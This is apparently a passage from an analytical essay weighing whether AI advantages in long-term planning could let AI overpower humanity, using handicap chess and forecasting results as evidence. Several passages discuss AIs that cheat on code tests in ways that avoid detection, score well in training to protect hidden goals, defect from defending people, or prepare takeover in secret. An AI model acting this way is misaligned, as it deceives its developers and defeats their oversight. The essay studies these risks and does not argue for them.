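Paul Christiano, who helped develop a way to train AI from human feedback, agreed with part of the essay in a 2022 reply. He wrote that AI would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks, and he shared the essay's doubts that an AI would outwit humanity with elaborate schemes. But he thought AIs could acquire long-term goals that nobody had asked for, even if they were worse than people at long-term planning.

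Suppose a company trains an AI to write code for its website. It could have experts read the code, or it could run the code and reward the AI if the first hour's figures look good. Running the code is a better test of whether it works, so competition pushes companies towards it. But this also rewards code that hides errors or fakes user reports. Weeks later, the company discovers some of these tricks and retrains the AI with them labelled as bad examples. The AI may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only in ways that nobody will discover later, which requires it to consider what happens long after the task ends.

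Simply choosing between models can have the same effect. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 models have long-term goals and behave well during testing, while the other 950 have short-term goals. If 90% of the 950 cheat and the company rejects them, 95 models with short-term goals are left, and the share of models with long-term goals rises from 5% to about a third.

An AI that already had a long-term goal would also have a reason to score well in training, because training might otherwise change that goal. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason, so you can't tell from a good score which goal an AI has. At the time, Christiano put the chance of a serious problem of this kind at about 25%, and his "wild" guess for the cheating problem was 40%.

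Barak and Edelman argued that a long-term goal won't reliably emerge from short-term training unless it is linked to what the training rewards. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word of a text. If it were trying to maximise its total score on text it wrote itself, it could repeat "blah" forever, since after ten or so repetitions the next "blah" is almost certain. It doesn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. Christiano describes a way the link could arise, in which an AI does each short task well in order to protect a goal unrelated to the task.

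Edelman replied that this would defeat the essay's argument only if it happened in practically every system. Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if only some systems were deceptive, but added that people might not be able to tell which ones. That seems right, because a single trustworthy AI could help people a great deal only if they knew which one to trust.

Edelman also expected companies to notice cheating, because it would hurt their profits. Barak suggested dividing the work between AIs with separate, measurable targets, so that one writes code and another is rewarded for finding bugs. Christiano liked the idea but wasn't sure how far it would work. He compared it to a layperson overseeing senior software engineers who argue about each other's work and care only about looking good that day.

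### Does growth settle down?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected to the essay's use of chaos theory. A long-range weather forecast can be no more accurate than the historical average, because the weather stays within fixed bounds. Kosoy argued that wealth and technology have no such average to return to. They have long been growing and are still far from any physical limit, which leaves a better long-term planner plenty of room to gain a lead.

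Suppose two companies start out the same size. One grows by 8% a year and the other by 6%, with random good and bad years for both. After 30 years the first will typically be about 75% larger, although nobody could have forecast either company's profits in any particular year.

Barak answered that one can separate the lasting trend from the chaos around it, and that a fairly simple rule captures the trend best. In the long run the rest is noise, and complicated rules lose their advantage because they are more sensitive to it. Kosoy wasn't convinced, and replied that fast and slow processes affect each other, so a planner can begin with the slow ones and work back to what to do now.

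Barak's answer works better for forecasting than for planning. A simple rule can forecast a company's growth by extending its past trend, but the company's managers want to know which products would make it grow faster, and skill may help a lot with that. Still, a good long-term plan may also be simple. In CEO-Bench, a program that spent the same amounts every day finished with more money than any AI agent, though its designers had tuned it to the benchmark's market.

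### Short plans

Another commenter argued that even if AI has no advantage in long-term strategy, a capable AI would choose a short, simple plan that relied on its strengths, such as hacking or engineering. If so, the fourth step could be true without protecting anyone.

But people would also have powerful short-term AIs for hacking and engineering. To win, the attacker would need a further advantage, such as surprise, better technology, or defensive AIs that don't do what people want. Barak expects attackers and defenders to keep racing to find security holes, with AI helping both.

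Kosoy pointed out that defenders first have to specify what they want their AIs to do. They might, for instance, prove that a program is secure on ideal hardware and then lose to an attack on a flaw in the real hardware. Proving that precautions against a biological attack will work would be even harder. Christiano worried that if AI systems in general have bad goals, the ones guarding people may join the attackers. This is the most serious gap in Barak and Edelman's argument, because AI help is an advantage only if it is loyal.

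A reader of Barak's blog added that the AI needs only one plan that gives it a big advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to show that no such plan exists. But the AI would have to recognise the right plan before trying it, and a failed attempt could alert everyone.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess programs are much better than people, so handicap games can show how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. The developers of Leela Chess Zero have adapted their program to play well with some of its pieces missing. The table shows results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The scores against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (lkaufman, 2025), a post by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project.

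| Leela plays without | Speed | Human opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Fast | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Fast | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Fast | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Slow | 17 club players and masters | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Its queen, with the human missing a knight | Fast | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 20–14 |
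| Its queen | Very fast | Nakamura | Drew |

Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could win more games than they lost against Leela in the queen-for-knight version. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Xiong, whose fast-chess rating is over 2700, ended with a winning score. The next best player lost 32–25. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, because it tends to block the position until its opponent has to give back some of the extra material to make progress.

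People do much better when they have time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a slow game is even for a player rated about 2400 when Leela starts without a rook, and for a player rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. The world's best players are rated around 2800, so they should beat Leela in slow games if it starts without a knight. In the rook games, people played roughly 600 rating points better at slow speeds than at fast ones, enough to turn an even match into one where they'd score about 97%. The 600-point figure is rough because different people played the fast and slow games.

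So skill can make up for a surprising lack of resources, but only up to a point. In chess, a player with only a king can't win, however skilled. The limit is lower when the less skilled side has more time, which suggests that people would benefit from anything that slows a conflict down.

In Jerusalem, Leela won by keeping the board so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. Every human who won a rook game had an accuracy score of at least 97%, while some lost with scores above 90%. Complexity helped the stronger player here, whereas Barak and Edelman expect it to reduce a stronger planner's advantage. Leela benefited because it can calculate its way through a complicated position much better than a person can, but no one can do that in a truly chaotic situation.

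None of these players had help from a computer, and Kaufman would have refused the prize to anyone he suspected of using one. A player who started with an extra rook and copied the moves of a top program such as Stockfish would win almost every game. To this extent, chess supports Barak and Edelman, since people with equally good tools and more resources should win.

But the person in that team only passes on the moves. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partners would add nothing. If human partners also come to add nothing in strategy, people's safety will depend on whether their AI acts in their interests.

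Chess also shows that a player can dominate without seeing further in every situation. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way through. A person can easily see that it's a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search gets close to the point where the rules make the game a draw for lack of progress. It doesn't search far enough ahead for this position, yet its rating is more than 800 points above the highest any human has achieved.

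### Luck, secrecy and new moves

Chess players can see the whole board, and nothing in the game happens by chance. If a coin toss decided half of all games, a program with an 800-point rating lead would score about 75% instead of 99%.

Two commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* disagree about what this means for real conflicts. One thinks the world is so much more complex than chess that even a small advantage in intelligence is probably decisive. The other replies that under great uncertainty, an advantage matters only on average over a very long time, so it might not matter in a single struggle for control of the world. The second is right about small advantages, but a large one could still decide a single contest.

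Hidden information can help either side. An AI that doesn't know how people will respond can't calculate its moves the way Leela does. But it may be able to prepare in secret, so that its developers might not know a contest had begun, whereas a chess program has to make every move in full view of its opponent.

The rules of chess also fix what each side can do. Leela can't add pieces to the board or make its opponent's pieces change sides, but an AI in the real world could earn money, recruit people or invent something. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no cleverer than people could win if they quickly came to rival humanity in numbers and resources. In that case they wouldn't need better foresight.

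People can make unexpected moves too. They can switch off data centres or stop supplying chips, and they start with nearly all of the world's resources. Physics also limits what anyone can invent. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives the example of energy, where the physics is so well understood that a superintelligence would probably build something people had already considered. Open rules give intelligence more ways to help, but starting with more resources is still an advantage.

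### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draw a different lesson from chess. Someone playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but they can confidently predict that they'll lose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a war between people and superintelligent machines to be just as one-sided. On this view, people shouldn't be reassured that nobody can describe in detail how the AI would win.

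*One Extinction Scenario*, from the book's online supplement, applies the same idea to Yudkowsky and Soares's story of how AI might kill everyone. They don't present the story as a prediction, because any detailed path becomes unlikely after a few uncertain choices. But they argue that the outcome can be easier to predict than the path if many paths lead to it.

They are right that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. But people can be confident about Stockfish because programs have played huge numbers of games from equal positions. Nobody has a record like that for conflicts between AI and humanity, and the two sides wouldn't start equal. In the handicap games, someone who looked only at skill would have picked the wrong winner when Leela started without its queen, even though Leela is a far better player than Xiong.

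Having many plans also helps the AI only if they don't share a weak point. For example, if every plan depends on the AI secretly copying itself, people can block them all by preventing that.

### The premises since 2022

Some of Barak and Edelman's premises look weaker than they did in 2022. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train language models to write code, solve mathematical problems and act as agents. They often reward the model for its results, the kind of feedback that worried Christiano. This doesn't show that today's models have long-term goals, but the essay's argument can't depend on developers avoiding that kind of training.

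Long-term AI also looks more realistic. In 2022 Barak and Edelman treated it as an open question. By 2026 language models were running simulated companies for 500 days, and although most did badly, the best were improving quickly. Leela's results make it riskier to assume that people would be safe just because they have more resources.

The claim about shrinking returns has held up better. In forecasting contests, AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly overtaking them. However, the questions were mostly about events weeks or months ahead, the range in which Barak and Edelman's sketch suggests extra ability should help most. These results don't show that AI's advantage shrinks at longer horizons, because nobody has yet been able to score AI forecasts five or ten years ahead.

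If the professionals in the Metaculus contests use AI, as other top forecasters do, those contests are a small test of the match Barak and Edelman consider fair, between an AI and people who have AI help. So far the professionals have kept up, at least on short-term forecasts.
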